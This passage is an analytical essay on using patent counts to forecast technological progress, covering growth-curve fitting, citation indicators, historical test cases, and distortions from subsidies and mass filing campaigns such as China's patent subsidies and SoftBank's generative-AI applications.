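The usual curve, the logistic, comes from population biology, where growth slows as a population approaches the most that its environment can support. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies it to the spread of new ways to generate electricity. For patents, it has this form:

*new patents per year = r × N × (1 − N ÷ L)*

N is the number of patents so far, r is the initial growth rate, and L is the ceiling, the number that inventors will ever file on the technology. With an r of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, the total grows by 9 percent a year when it stands at 10, by 5 percent at 50 and by 1 percent at 90. Solving the equation gives the total at any time t:

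*N(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))*

The midpoint, m, is the date when the total reaches half the ceiling and annual filings peak. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) gives an equivalent formula and cautions that many growth processes do not follow it.

An analyst calculates the running total of patents for each year and has a computer find the L, r and m that best fit those totals. Dividing the current total by L gives the stage of development. Suppose the best fit has a ceiling (L) of 10,000, an r of 0.4 and a midpoint (m) of 2020. By 2025 the total would be about 8,800, or 88 percent of the ceiling. Annual filings would have peaked at about 1,000 in 2020 and would drop below 100 by 2030, so the analyst would call the technology mature.

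The forecast depends on which curve is fitted to the data. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, forecasters mostly use the logistic or the Gompertz curve. The logistic is symmetrical and grows fastest at half its ceiling, while the Gompertz grows fastest earlier, at about 37 percent of its ceiling. If annual filings peak when the cumulative total is 1,000, the logistic implies a ceiling of 2,000 and the Gompertz one of about 2,700.

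Either curve forecasts the number of patents. Using it to forecast capability also requires assuming that performance levels off when filings do, and that assumption fails in several of the cases below.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Every logistic curve starts out almost exponential, so the first years of data contain very little information about the ceiling. The three curves in the table all start from 50 patents and have nearly the same growth rates, but their ceilings differ by a factor of 20.

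| | Ceiling 5,000 (r = 0.31) | Ceiling 20,000 (r = 0.30) | Ceiling 100,000 (r = 0.298) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in year 2 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| Total in year 4 | 169 | 165 | 164 |
| Total in year 6 | 305 | 299 | 298 |
| Total in year 8 | 538 | 538 | 540 |
| Share of ceiling in year 8 | 11 percent | 3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Year of peak filings | 14.8 | 20.0 | 25.5 |
| Total in year 20 | 4,160 | 10,060 | 16,240 |

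In the first eight years the curves never differ by more than seven patents. Chance alone would typically change a total of 300 by about 17, so no statistical test could tell the curves apart. Yet filings peak almost 11 years later on the highest curve than on the lowest, and by year 20 the totals differ by a factor of four. Curve-fitting software will still report a single best ceiling, but one or two extra patents can change that estimate greatly.

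*Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023), which fits logistic curves to patents on connected devices, acknowledges that the estimated ceiling can be uncertain and unstable for emerging technologies. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) argues that accuracy drops sharply when a technology does not follow the assumed curve. The data give a reliable estimate of the ceiling only around the curve's midpoint, when annual filings stop growing. By then the forecaster has missed the period of fastest growth, and the publication delay hides the turning point for another 18 months.

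### How well the curve describes the past

In the largest historical check, *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation* (1999), the economist Birgitte Andersen sorted all US patents granted from 1890 to 1990 into 56 technological groups. She calculated a stock of patents for each group, with each patent losing one-thirtieth of its weight every year, and looked for periods when the stock grew.

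Of 140 growth periods that lasted at least five years, 106 (76 percent) met her conditions for an S-curve. The curve had to account for more than 94 percent of the variation in the stock, and growth had to start low on the curve. The stock also had to reach at least 60 percent of its estimated ceiling, because an S-curve looks like exponential growth before its midpoint. In 72 of the 106 periods, the stock passed 90 percent of the estimated ceiling.

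This is good evidence that patent growth often slows gradually, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the slowdown. Andersen ended each growth period at a peak, which she identified from the two years of decline that followed. Growth usually slows before a peak, so this choice of endpoint favours S-curves. The close fits are also weaker evidence than they look, because a 30-year patent stock changes smoothly and the formula has four adjustable numbers. For a five-year period, that is almost as many adjustable numbers as data points.

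Andersen's data also show that growth in patenting usually resumed after reaching a ceiling, so a ceiling may not mark the end of a technology. Only 6 of the 56 groups had a single growth period between 1920 and 1990, and the other 50 had between two and six. Her groups are broad, such as semiconductors or aircraft, so a new wave may reflect a different technology within the same group. A single curve fitted to a broad field can't predict such a wave.

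Patent offices and researchers have tried to improve on the single curve by adding other data. *Technology life cycle analysis method based on patent documents* describes a model that compares a new technology with technologies at known stages on several patent indicators, then assigns it the stage of the closest match. EPO's *Assessing the life cycle of technologies* combines the trend in filings with the number of applicants. Universities typically file a larger share of applications early in the life cycle, and a shrinking number of applicants can mean an industry is consolidating. The EPO also advises checking products, markets and substitute technologies.

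### Detecting new fields from citations

Forecasters can fit a growth curve only to a field that is already defined. In *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation*, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) tried to find new fields before the patent office recognised them, by grouping patents according to which patents cite them.

For each patent, the researchers add up the citations from each of 36 broad categories of technology, giving less weight to citations from patents with long reference lists. They ignore citations from the patent's own category, because they are looking for inventions that other fields have taken up. They then scale the 36 totals so that only the proportions matter. For example, a patent with a weighted score of 0.3 from coatings and 0.4 from surgical instruments ends up with 0.6 and 0.8, and zeros elsewhere. Patents with similar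 proportions fall into the same cluster, and a new branch in the clusters is a candidate for a new field.

The researchers tested this on the agriculture, food and textiles category. In 1997 the US patent office created class 442, for fabrics, and moved older patents into it. Using only data up to January 1991, the method sorted the category into seven clusters, one of which closely matched the patents the office later moved. The correlation between the cluster and the class was 0.91.

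This is a real result from data six years older than the class, but class 442 was not really a new technology in 1991. It already had 2,815 patents, about 15 percent of the category, and grew by 55 percent by the end of 1999, against 36 percent for the whole category. The method may have detected an established body of work that the patent office was slow to label. Érdi and colleagues chose the category partly because it had a recent new class, and left a wider search for later, so the test cannot show how often the method raises false alarms. They warn that small clusters, where a young technology would first appear, are less reliable and need expert review.

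### Technology cycle time

Technology cycle time is another indicator, meant to measure whether a field has sped up. *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress* (Kayal, 1999) defines it as the median age of the earlier patents cited on a patent's front page. If a patent cites others that are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 years old, its cycle time is 5 years. Short cycle times are supposed to mean that each generation of inventions quickly replaces the one before.

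Kayal compared US patents on superconductors and semiconductors from 1974 to 1994. In 1986 physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and specialists agreed that research then accelerated. The cycle time for superconductors shortened after 1987 and fell below that of semiconductors in 1993. For the new materials, it jumped from 1.8 years in 1988, the first year with separate figures, to 10.2 in 1989, then fell steadily to 3.4 in 1993. For the older ones, it stayed between 6.6 and 7.9 years through 1993, then dropped to 5.0 in 1994.

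Kayal concluded that the indicator matched the specialists' view. But part of the fall after 1989 may reflect the age of the field. Inventors working on a three-year-old discovery had few recent patents to cite, so they cited older work. A few years later they could cite one another, and the median age of the cited patents would have fallen even if the materials had not improved.

The comparison with semiconductors is also misleading about performance. In the MIT group's data, processors improved almost four times as fast as the critical temperature of superconductors, although the two records cover different periods. High-temperature superconductors then remained niche products for decades. Most are brittle ceramics, and manufacturers struggled to make them into long, flexible wires. A forecaster who took the short cycle time of 1993 as a sign that products were imminent would have been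 wrong.

Cycle time was more useful for comparing countries. For semiconductor patents in 1989–94, it averaged 3.7 years for South Korea and 4.1 for Taiwan, compared with 5.5 for the United States. South Korea and Taiwan were then beginning to make leading-edge chips. Newcomers tend to adopt the latest technology and cite recent patents, so a short cycle may be a sign that a country is catching up. Kayal found that Germany did not fit the pattern and wrote that the results could not be generalised without more studies.

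### Machine tools, the standard success

Advocates of patent forecasting often rely on the case of computer numerical control (CNC), in which a computer guides the machine that cuts metal parts. In 1997 the German management researcher Holger Ernst used CNC to argue that patent applications follow a technology's life cycle. He treated the early years of slower growth in applications as the introduction stage, the years of rapid growth as the growth stage, the plateau as maturity and any later fall as decline.

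Ernst (2003), in *Patent information for strategic technology management*, cites related work on 50 German mechanical engineering companies. When a company filed important patents, its sales rose two to three years after the first filing. The data covered machine-tool makers from 1984 to 1992, and applications to the European Patent Office had a larger effect than national ones. Because applications are published 18 months after filing, outsiders would have 6 to 18 months of warning. Ernst notes that this publication delay may be too long in industries with short technology cycles.

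The lead time is useful for judging which company will gain sales, but it is much weaker evidence that patents gave early warning of CNC itself. Japan rose from the fourth-largest producer of machine tools in 1975 to the largest in 1982, as CNC lathes and machining centres took over the market, and the German data begin only in 1984.

For the industry as a whole, patents seem to have increased too late to warn of the switch from conventional machines to CNC. Ehrnberg and Jacobsson (1997), in *Indicators of Discontinuous Technological-Change*, found that relative prices and the arrival of new firms changed first. Patents and scientific publications increased only as CNC machines spread on a large scale. In a later switch, from single CNC machines to flexible manufacturing systems, the arrival of new firms and the number of publications changed some years before the systems were widely used.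 Ehrnberg and Jacobsson concluded that researchers did not yet understand when each indicator gives a warning.

Both sets of findings can be true. A company that patents more than its rivals may sell more two years later, even though buyers across the industry have already chosen the new technology.

### Clean energy, where falling patents looked like failure

In 2019 analysts at the International Energy Agency and the OECD reported a steep fall in patents on technologies that limit climate change. Climate Home News' *Cleantech patent applications plummet, sparking fears for innovation* gives the figures.

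| Sector | Peak | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 1,256 (2011) | 285 | −77 percent |
| Buildings | 918 (2011) | 298 | −68 percent |
| Transport | 740 (2014) | 259 | −65 percent |

The analysts called the decline "a stark warning", because an invention can take years to reduce costs. They credited cheap wind and solar power to research from the 1990s and 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *Clean Technology Innovation Is in Decline* (2017) had already reported a similar drop. It cited a count by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, showing that annual US clean-energy patents doubled between 2001 and 2014 and then fell by 9 percent. Brookings counted granted patents, which probably explains why its peak came later.

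Truncation may have exaggerated the drop in 2018, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because patents on health and communications grew over the same period. Later data also show a real but milder slowdown. In EPO figures compiled with the IEA, international patent families in low-carbon energy grew by 12.5 percent a year before 2013, slumped between 2014 and 2016, and then grew by 3.3 percent a year.

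Solar power kept getting cheaper throughout this period, so a forecaster who treated falling patent counts as a sign of slowing progress would have been wrong. Two of the three analysts behind the 2019 warning later reconsidered the causes in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector* (Popp, Pless and colleagues, 2020). The paper confirmed a sharp decline in clean-energy patents and start-ups from about 2010, but found some evidence that the cause might have been the success of existing technologies. A draft of the paper describes significant improvements in the cost and performance of renewables.

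The earlier warning is hard to refute because the analysts did not specify how long the lag would be. If fewer inventions in the 2010s lead to slower cost reductions in the 2030s, they will have been right. But without a date, the warning is of little use for forecasting the next five years.

Because the total combined a growing field with a shrinking one, it also hid the growth in batteries and the reason for the other field's decline. The India Energy Storage Alliance cites EPO and IEA figures in which patents on batteries and other electricity storage grew by 14 percent a year between 2005 and 2018, four times the average for all fields. The EPO reports that its battery filings have risen by 340 percent since 2016. Commercial success rose along with patents, and the lithium-ion market passed $150 billion in 2025.

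### What causes the divergence, and how to spot it

The cases suggest four reasons why patents and progress separate. Each of them leaves signs outside the patent record.

| Cause | Example | Effect on patents | Sign available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or fashion | US clean technology after 2009 | Filings surge, then level off | A spending programme with an end date |
| Unsolved engineering barrier | High-temperature superconductors | Activity rises and cycle time shortens | No product that meets buyers' requirements |
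| Shift from invention to manufacturing | Solar power | Filings fall | Rising output and falling prices |
| Dominant design | Established product markets | Filings fall late in the market's life | Fewer rival designs, with steady sales |

Subsidies change the amount of research, so a resulting surge in patents may reflect real work but be a poor guide to the technology's prospects. IPWatchdog's *Patent Trends Study Part Eleven* (2019) attributes the earlier growth of US cleantech patents to government stimulus money and notes that the growth ended when the stimulus ended. An analyst can check for this by comparing when the surge and the public funding began, and by asking whether private companies are investing their own money.

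A fashionable field can keep attracting patents for a while because companies respond to one another's filings. Ernst recommends that companies spend more in fields where patent applications are growing quickly, particularly where they already have a strong position. If many companies follow this advice, each one's filings give the others a reason to invest, and the number of patents rises without any new evidence that the technology works. Measured performance is the best check, because a fashionable field with no technical progress will have a growing number of patents but flat performance.

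An engineering barrier is harder to recognise from patents because it may lead to more patents, as teams propose competing ways around the same obstacle. An analyst can list what a commercial product would need, such as a kilometre of flexible wire at a certain price, and compare the best demonstration with that list. By 1987, superconductors already had a critical temperature high enough for cooling with cheap liquid nitrogen, but they still lacked a practical wire. Neither the number of patents nor the cycle time measured progress towards one.

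When a technology moves into mass production, companies can cut costs by building larger factories and wasting less material, often without a patentable invention. Forecasters describe this with an experience curve:

*cost = a × X^(−b)*

X is the number of units the industry has ever made, and a and b are constants. With a b of 0.32, cost falls by about 20 percent each time total production doubles. A tenfold increase in total production cuts the cost by about half, whatever happens to patents. This effect of production on cost probably accounts for part of the solar case. Production and price figures were available while patents were falling, and a forecaster who plotted price against total production would have expected prices to keep falling.

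Companies patent rival versions of a product until most makers adopt one, called the dominant design, and then have less reason to. Agarwal (1998) followed product markets over their life cycles and found that patenting declines in the later years. Axios (2019) reports that IEA and OECD analysts considered a similar explanation for clean energy, in which companies patent less once a technology is mature. The IEA's *New analysis of patent data highlights need to accelerate innovation* later attributed the fall in renewable-energy patents since 2012 partly to maturity.

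A fall in patents can also mean that a technology has failed. Sales distinguish failure from maturity because they hold steady or grow when one design has become standard, and shrink when buyers have lost interest. Forecasters must also rule out changes in filing habits, like the one that distorted the hybrid corn estimates.

### How often the methods work

None of the studies discussed here measures how often patent forecasts are right overall, which would require counting failures as well as successes. Most published tests start with technologies already known to be important.

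Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, tested how early four citation measures could pick out 112 historically significant US patents from 6.2 million. Other researchers had chosen the 112 with the help of experts. The most successful measure was an age-corrected version of PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, in which a citation counts for more if it comes from a patent that is itself well cited. It beat simple citation counts for roughly the first ten years after a patent's issue. They also found that patents collect citations much more slowly than scientific papers do, which makes early detection harder.

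The test measures how highly the method ranks patents already known to be historic. A forecaster doesn't know which patents those will be and has to start from the ranking, where even the top 1 percent contains some 62,000 patents. If all 112 historic patents were in that group, they would make up only about one in 550. The experts' list is surely incomplete, but it would have to be many times longer for a high rank to be convincing evidence that a patent will change an industry.

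Smaller studies have the same limitation. *How to predict the development of breakthrough technologies* (Verkruijsse, 2010) compared databases of news articles and scientific papers with the histories of 14 breakthroughs, including nylon and the polio vaccine. The pattern of news coverage matched the history in about half the cases. All 14 had reached the market, so the study could not show how often similar coverage precedes a failure, and it did not test patents.

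Different kinds of evidence also do not appear in a reliable order. A common model expects scientific papers first, then engineering papers, patents and finally newspaper articles. *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle* (Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen, 2011) checked this for three technologies and found that the sequence can occur when science drives the innovation, but is not a general rule.

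In 2006 Tugrul Daim and colleagues combined growth curves with patent and publication data to forecast fuel cells, food safety technology and optical storage. R&D Today reports that the results helped them validate the approach, but a forecast can't be validated before its date arrives. Fuel cells have since lost most of the electric car market to batteries. Comparing the 2006 curves with what happened would be more informative than fitting new ones.

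A fair test would start with a list of technologies drawn up in advance for another purpose, such as the annual lists of breakthrough technologies in *MIT Technology Review*. Researchers could forecast the progress of every entry using only the patents visible when the list was published, then score the forecasts against what had happened a decade later. Lists from before 2016 are now old enough for this, and they include technologies that never reached the market.

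## Recognising filings made for reasons other than invention

Subsidies and fashion can draw real research into a field that later disappoints. Owners can also file more patents without doing more research, because the patents themselves are useful to them. This raises the propensity to patent, so patent counts overstate the growth in research. China's patent subsidies inflated its national totals in this way, and in 2025 one Japanese company's filings inflated the world figures for generative AI.

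### Why owners file

In the 1994 survey by Cohen and colleagues, nearly all the managers who had patented a new product wanted to stop rivals copying it, which is what patent law is for. About 82 percent also wanted to block rivals from patenting related inventions. About 59 percent hoped to avoid lawsuits, and just under half wanted a stronger position in negotiations or a better reputation.

A company may patent three battery designs and build only one, using the other two patents to block rivals. The research behind all three may be real, but only the design it builds will affect a product's performance. Companies also file patents to use in bargaining, which matters most where a single product uses inventions that many companies own. A chip maker with a large portfolio can answer a lawsuit with one of its own, so each company has a reason to match its rivals' filings. Bronwyn Hall and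 Rosemarie Ziedonis described such portfolio races in a 2001 study of US semiconductor firms, whose patents per research dollar roughly doubled between 1982 and 1992.

Young companies also file to impress investors. In a later study, David Hsu and Ziedonis found that when a semiconductor start-up's stock of applications doubled, investors valued it about 28 percent higher. This may be partly because better start-ups have more to patent, but founders still have a reason to file.

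Governments also encourage filings by setting targets for the number of patents, paying applicants' fees, and using patents to decide who gets a promotion or a tax cut. In China, a company with official high-tech status pays 15 percent corporate income tax instead of 25 percent. To get that status, it must score more than 70 out of 100 in an assessment, in which intellectual property is worth up to 30 points.

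As with search errors, strategic filing harms a forecast mainly when it changes, which happens when an incentive starts, stops or changes size.

### China's subsidies and their effect

Shanghai began to subsidise patent applications in 1999, and most Chinese provinces had a similar programme by 2007. Some local governments paid the filing fees, and others paid a reward when the office granted the patent. The national five-year plan for 2011–15 added a target of 3.3 invention patents for every 10,000 people. (An invention patent is the ordinary, fully examined kind. China also grants utility models, which last ten years and get a much lighter check.)

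Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright studied the city of Zhangjiagang, which sharply raised its patent subsidies in 2006 while neighbouring cities did not. Filings in Zhangjiagang rose, largely because applicants split inventions into several applications with fewer claims each.

Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in 2015 that subsidies had increased patent counts by more than 30 percent among large and medium-sized industrial firms. They also found that patents still moved with R&D spending and financial results, so the counts were still somewhat informative. If a subsidy raises filings by 30 percent over three years, it adds about 9 percentage points to annual growth in those years and nothing afterwards, so a forecaster who extrapolates from those years will overestimate the field's momentum.

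Sun, Lei, Wright and colleagues reported in 2021 that Chinese patent applications jump every December, when officials are trying to meet annual targets, and that these applications are of lower quality on average. Albert Hu, Peng Zhang and Lijing Zhao studied the surge in Chinese patenting between 2007 and 2011 and found that the link between a firm's patents and its R&D had weakened.

### The campaign against "abnormal" applications

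In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the middle of that year. Subsidies for granted patents had to fall by at least 25% a year and end by 2025. Two months later the office published a list of "abnormal" practices, including filing near-identical applications, fabricating data, and submitting inventions generated mainly at random by computer.

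The office identified about 815,000 abnormal applications in 2021, equal to roughly one in six of all the filings it received that year. Applicants withdrew nearly all of those in the first batches. The office has also changed what it rewards. The 2021–25 plan replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents, such as those with a foreign equivalent or those kept in force for more than ten years.

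Invention applications at the Chinese office grew by about 23 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, then fell by 9 percent in 2019 as the office tightened its rules. They rose from about 1.5 million in 2020 to 1.68 million in 2023, or about 4 percent a year. WIPO counted 3.9 million applications worldwide for 2025, of which applicants from China filed about 1.9 million. That figure includes their filings abroad, so it is not quite comparable with the Chinese office's totals. Utility models fell more sharply, and the office granted a third fewer in 2023 than in 2021.

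Filings may have kept growing because invention grew or because some incentives remained. If subsidies had inflated the count by 30 percent and their effect had vanished, filings should have dropped by 23 percent, other things equal. For filings to rise 12 percent by 2023 instead, underlying invention would have had to grow by about 45 percent in three years. Much of the growth could be real, since China's R&D spending rose by about 36 percent over the period. But the tax status remains an incentive, and payments for granted patents were still being phased out in those years.

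The clean-up also creates an error in the opposite direction, because a chart that covers both 2015 and 2021 understates the growth of serious research. Applications that owners withdraw within 18 months of the priority date normally never become public, so the databases still include low-value filings from 2015 but lack many similar ones from 2021.

### Evidence that Chinese quality has risen

Chinese applicants also succeed at foreign patent offices, where China's local officials have no say. In 2017 Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang pointed to fast growth in the patents that foreign offices granted to Chinese firms, and attributed part of the boom to larger markets and rising wages. Local governments subsidised foreign filings too, but subsidies don't affect whether a US examiner finds an invention new.

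The Japan Patent Office's *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025), a survey of AI patents worldwide, can be used to test for abandonment. It divides patent families on core AI methods into those that have lapsed or that their owners withdrew, those still pending, and those in force.

| Country | Lapsed or withdrawn | Pending | In force | In force, as share of those no longer pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59,375 | 239,558 | 142,386 | 71 percent |
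| United States | 10,686 | 20,891 | 20,962 | 66 percent |
| Japan | 2,821 | 4,392 | 2,549 | 47 percent |
| South Korea | 2,359 | 25,502 | 1,763 | 43 percent |

Chinese AI patents survive slightly better than American ones on this measure. If most were worthless, owners should have dropped more of them by now. The comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because its AI patents are younger on average and their owners have had fewer renewal fees to pay. More than half of the Chinese families are still pending, and nobody knows how many will be granted.

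Discounting Chinese patents by a fixed percentage would be misleading, because the share filed for reasons other than invention differed by year, province and type of patent. That share has probably shrunk since 2021, so a Chinese patent series that starts in 2022 is easier to interpret than one that spans 2021.

### How SoftBank became the largest owner of generative-AI patents

SoftBank is a Japanese telecommunications and investment group and one of the largest backers of OpenAI. According to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), it has more patent families on generative AI than any other owner, with 2,985 published between 2014 and 2025, compared with 2,702 for the Chinese internet company Tencent and 1,083 for Google's parent, Alphabet. SoftBank filed nearly all of its families in 2023, and they became public in 2025. Only seven were published before 2024.

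The campaign began with SoftBank's founder, Son, who told shareholders in *CEO Message* (2023) that he had produced about 630 inventions in eight months, often by writing down ideas that came to him in his sleep. He expected that "most of them will turn out to be duds", but hoped for a few gems. In May and June 2023 the group invited all its employees to suggest uses for generative AI and received about 52,000 ideas in ten days. By December the contest was monthly and had drawn more than 110,000 ideas in total, according to 牧園 and 丹波 (2023), in *ソフトバンクのAI取組み*, a company presentation to the Japanese government. SoftBank also ran a student contest, whose rules transferred the rights in each idea to the group and allowed it to apply for patents.

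Makiuchi (2025), a Japanese patent attorney, told an international congress in Yokohama that the Japanese office published more than 3,500 AI applications from SoftBank Group in April 2025 alone. Many followed one template, in which a system automatically extracts a problem and generates a solution. Applications are published 18 months after their priority date, so these date from around October 2023, about four months after the first staff contest. SoftBank has not published a list matching contest ideas to applications, so the link is inferred from the timing, volume and repeated format.

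*AI Related Inventions in Japan* (Japan Patent Attorneys Association, 2024) ranked the leading AI applicants in Japan before these filings became visible. Fujitsu was first with 1,426 applications, followed by NTT with 1,123 and Hitachi with 921. SoftBank was not in the top 20, but it later published more AI applications in one month than the top three on that list combined.

Low costs make such a campaign possible. The Japanese office charges 14,000 yen to file an application, so 3,000 applications cost 42 million yen, or less than $300,000, plus the cost of writing them. Examination is a separate step that costs 178,000 yen for an application with ten claims, almost 13 times the filing fee, and the applicant has three years from filing to request it.

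SoftBank has not explained the filings in detail, and outside observers disagree about their purpose. WIPO connects them to the company's "broad strategic pivot toward AI", which includes data centres and a Japanese language model. Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*, a law-firm article about the whole field, says "these are not speculative filings". 박 (2026), in *[기고] 소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, a column by an adjunct professor at Dongguk University in Seoul, argues that SoftBank must intend to license or sell patents, or trade them with other companies. It also suggests that many of the applications are defensive publications, which make an idea public so that no one else can patent it.

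A company that is serious about AI could have any of these motives. But it can publish defensively without a working system, and a licensing portfolio can be valuable because it is large. Mondaq's assurance is hard to accept in the case of the field's biggest patent owner, because Son himself forecast duds.

### Japan's rank without SoftBank

SoftBank's filings moved Japan past South Korea into third place, behind China and the United States. WIPO counts 398 Japanese patent families in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, a growth rate of 210 percent a year and the fastest of any leading country. WIPO notes that Japan's growth would be "significantly more modest" without SoftBank but does not calculate the rate without the company.

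Removing SoftBank's 2,978 recent families leaves about 857 Japanese families in 2025. Japan's annual growth then falls to 47 percent, below China's 64 percent and about half the US rate of 92 percent.

Without SoftBank, Japan drops back to fourth, behind South Korea. WIPO gives South Korea's recent totals only in a chart, so this comparison relies on an estimate. In its 2024 report, WIPO counted 4,155 families for South Korea and 3,409 for Japan over 2014–2023, a gap of 746. South Korea therefore averaged 416 a year, and its 2023 figure was almost certainly higher because its output had been growing. Even starting from 416, the 21 percent annual growth that WIPO reports would give South Korea about 1,110 families over 2024 and 2025. To catch up, Japan without SoftBank would have needed more than 1,850 in those two years, but it had only 857 in 2025 and probably fewer in 2024.

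SoftBank's filings affect the world total less. The number of generative-AI patent families worldwide grew by 100 percent in 2025, or by 85 percent if SoftBank is excluded.

### Applications that AI helps to write

SoftBank's campaign may become easier to copy, because a language model can draft a description and claims in minutes. That removes much of the cost that used to discourage people from patenting minor ideas. Griliches thought rising wages had made owners more selective about filing, and cheaper drafting should make them less selective.

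There is still little evidence on how AI drafting has affected the number of filings. 박 reports hearing that many more individuals in South Korea used AI to file applications without an attorney in 2026, but gives no figures. US filings grew only slightly in the year to September 2025, so AI drafting had not yet caused a large increase there. Most applications filed after mid-2025 have not yet been published.

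Patent offices have responded in different ways. The Chinese office already treats randomly generated inventions as abnormal and can refuse them. The USPTO took a lighter approach. Its April 2024 guidance, summarised in a Japan Patent Office study of AI and patent law, lets applicants use AI tools but holds the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. South Korea is hiring more examiners in AI and computing. 박 notes that its average wait for examination fell from 16.1 months in 2024 to 14.7 months in 2025, though tens of thousands of applications from one company could reverse that.

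Courts and patent offices have been firmer about who can be an inventor. In the best-known case, Stephen Thaler named DABUS, an AI system he created, as the sole inventor on applications in many countries. The Tokyo District Court rejected the Japanese application in May 2024, and the Intellectual Property High Court upheld that decision in January 2025. In the United States, only a human can be an inventor. The USPTO's revised guidance of November 2025, cited in a later Japan Patent Office study, treats AI as a tool and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention.

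These rules protect the legal principle but give a forecaster little help. Applicants must name a person, so the inventor field looks the same whether that person spent years or minutes on the invention. A high number of applications per named inventor is one rough clue that little work went into each, since few people can produce dozens of serious inventions in a year.

### Six checks for a distorted count

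The checks below are ordered from least to most work. The thresholds are rules of thumb for deciding when to investigate, and no one has tested them as a way to sort good patents from bad.

| Check | Comparison | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top filer | Growth and rank with and without that owner | The owner has over 20 percent of a year's families, or removing it changes the rank or cuts growth by a third |
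| Share filed abroad | Same country, similar field, same age | The share is less than half the comparison |
| Grant rate | Same office, field and filing year, once most cases are decided | The rate is 15 percentage points lower |
| Renewal or abandonment | Patents of the same age at the same office | Owners drop them 1.5 times as often |
| Near-duplicate text | Other applications from the same owner | Over 10 percent share at least half their text with another |
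| Jump after a policy date | A region or field that the policy does not cover | The gap exceeds twice the normal monthly variation |

SoftBank's effect on Japan is visible at the first check. The company has 78 percent of Japan's generative-AI families for 2025, and removing it changes Japan's rank and cuts annual growth by more than three-quarters. The 20 percent limit suits large fields, but in a field with 14 families a year, three from one start-up would exceed it, so the change in growth when a filer is removed is a better guide.

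IPqwery's *SoftBank Group Corp* lists 165 records for the parent company in a database that appears to cover the United States, Canada, Europe and WIPO. The total includes trademarks and goes back to 2000. Even if every record were a generative-AI patent filed abroad, they would match at most 5.5 percent of the 2,985 families. In the EPO and OECD data on quantum technologies, 58 percent of Japanese families were international. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Filings by SoftBank's subsidiaries could raise its share somewhat. In China, where a low international share is normal, the same check would need to compare a company with other Chinese applicants.

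Few of the applications can have reached a decision yet, so the grant rate is not informative. Examination requests provide an earlier test, because a Japanese application lapses if nobody requests examination within three years of filing. The deadline for the 2023 filings passes during 2026. If SoftBank has paid to have only a few hundred examined, it probably never meant to turn the rest into patents. If it has paid for most of them, it has spent about 500 million yen on fees alone, and the case for treating them as real inventions becomes much stronger. Renewal data will not be available for several more years.

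The grant rate can also mislead as a measure of quality. Xibao Li's 2012 study of Chinese provinces found that the share of applications granted rose after the subsidies began, even though the subsidies had drawn in extra filings. Applicants can narrow their claims until an examiner accepts them, so a high grant rate is weaker evidence of good filings than a low rate is of padded ones.

To test for duplicates, an analyst can break each text into overlapping sequences of five words and compare two documents:

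*similarity = sequences in both ÷ sequences in either*

If two applications have 1,000 sequences each and share 800, their similarity is 800 ÷ 1,200, or 0.67. The test should leave out standard legal wording and compare applications from different families, because those in one family are supposed to match. Makiuchi's account of a common template suggests that many SoftBank applications would exceed the limit, though the comparison would have to be run to know how many. The test would miss Nokia's stock sentence about qubits, which is too short to raise the similarity much. To find it, the analyst must look for identical sentences that contain the search terms.

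The last check requires the dates of any subsidies, targets, tax rules or company campaigns that could affect filings. The first SoftBank contest was in mid-2023, a few months before the estimated priority dates, and other Japanese owners show no comparable jump. The check should also cover changes in patent office rules. In April 2022 Japan banned a kind of claim that refers back to several others in a chain. The share of applications using it fell from about 65 percent to 2.6 percent by 2025, according to *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026). An analyst who measured the quality of Japanese patents by the structure of their claims would see an abrupt change unrelated to research.

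When an owner fails several checks, deleting all its patents is usually too harsh, because some may cover real inventions. The analyst can publish the series with and without the owner, or cap the owner's count at that of the next-largest filer. For Japan in 2025, a forecaster would use a figure close to 857 to track the trend in research, and keep SoftBank's 2,978 as evidence of the company's plans.

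## Testing the method on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is a good test of patent forecasting because testers have measured its capability repeatedly since 2023 and companies have filed a very large number of AI patent applications. Patent counts do not identify the makers of the best models, and they showed the rise of language models only after ChatGPT was famous. They are more informative about which industries are using AI.

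### Which year the counts describe

The company figures come from IFI CLAIMS, a US business that sells patent data. Its *Inventing AI* (2026) describes 209,518 AI applications as "filed around the globe in 2025". That can't be literally true, because the study came out in July 2026, when most applications first filed after January 2025 were still secret.

IFI CLAIMS's 2025 figures almost certainly cover applications published, rather than filed, in 2025. Its *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* gives a total of 393,344 US applications across all technologies, close to the 393,476 in StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO*, which sorts applications by the year they became public. A count by filing date would be much higher, since the USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in the year to September 2025. According to the IFI CLAIMS glossary, "filing" is also sometimes used to mean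 "application". Most applications published in 2025 have priority dates between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so the figures reflect research done in the year or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The definition of an AI patent also differs between sources. WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, about twice IFI's number of applications, although a family can include several applications, so the number of families should be lower. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) makes up 8.7 percent of WIPO's total, or 37,808 families, and 23 percent of IFI's.

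### The biggest filers and the best models

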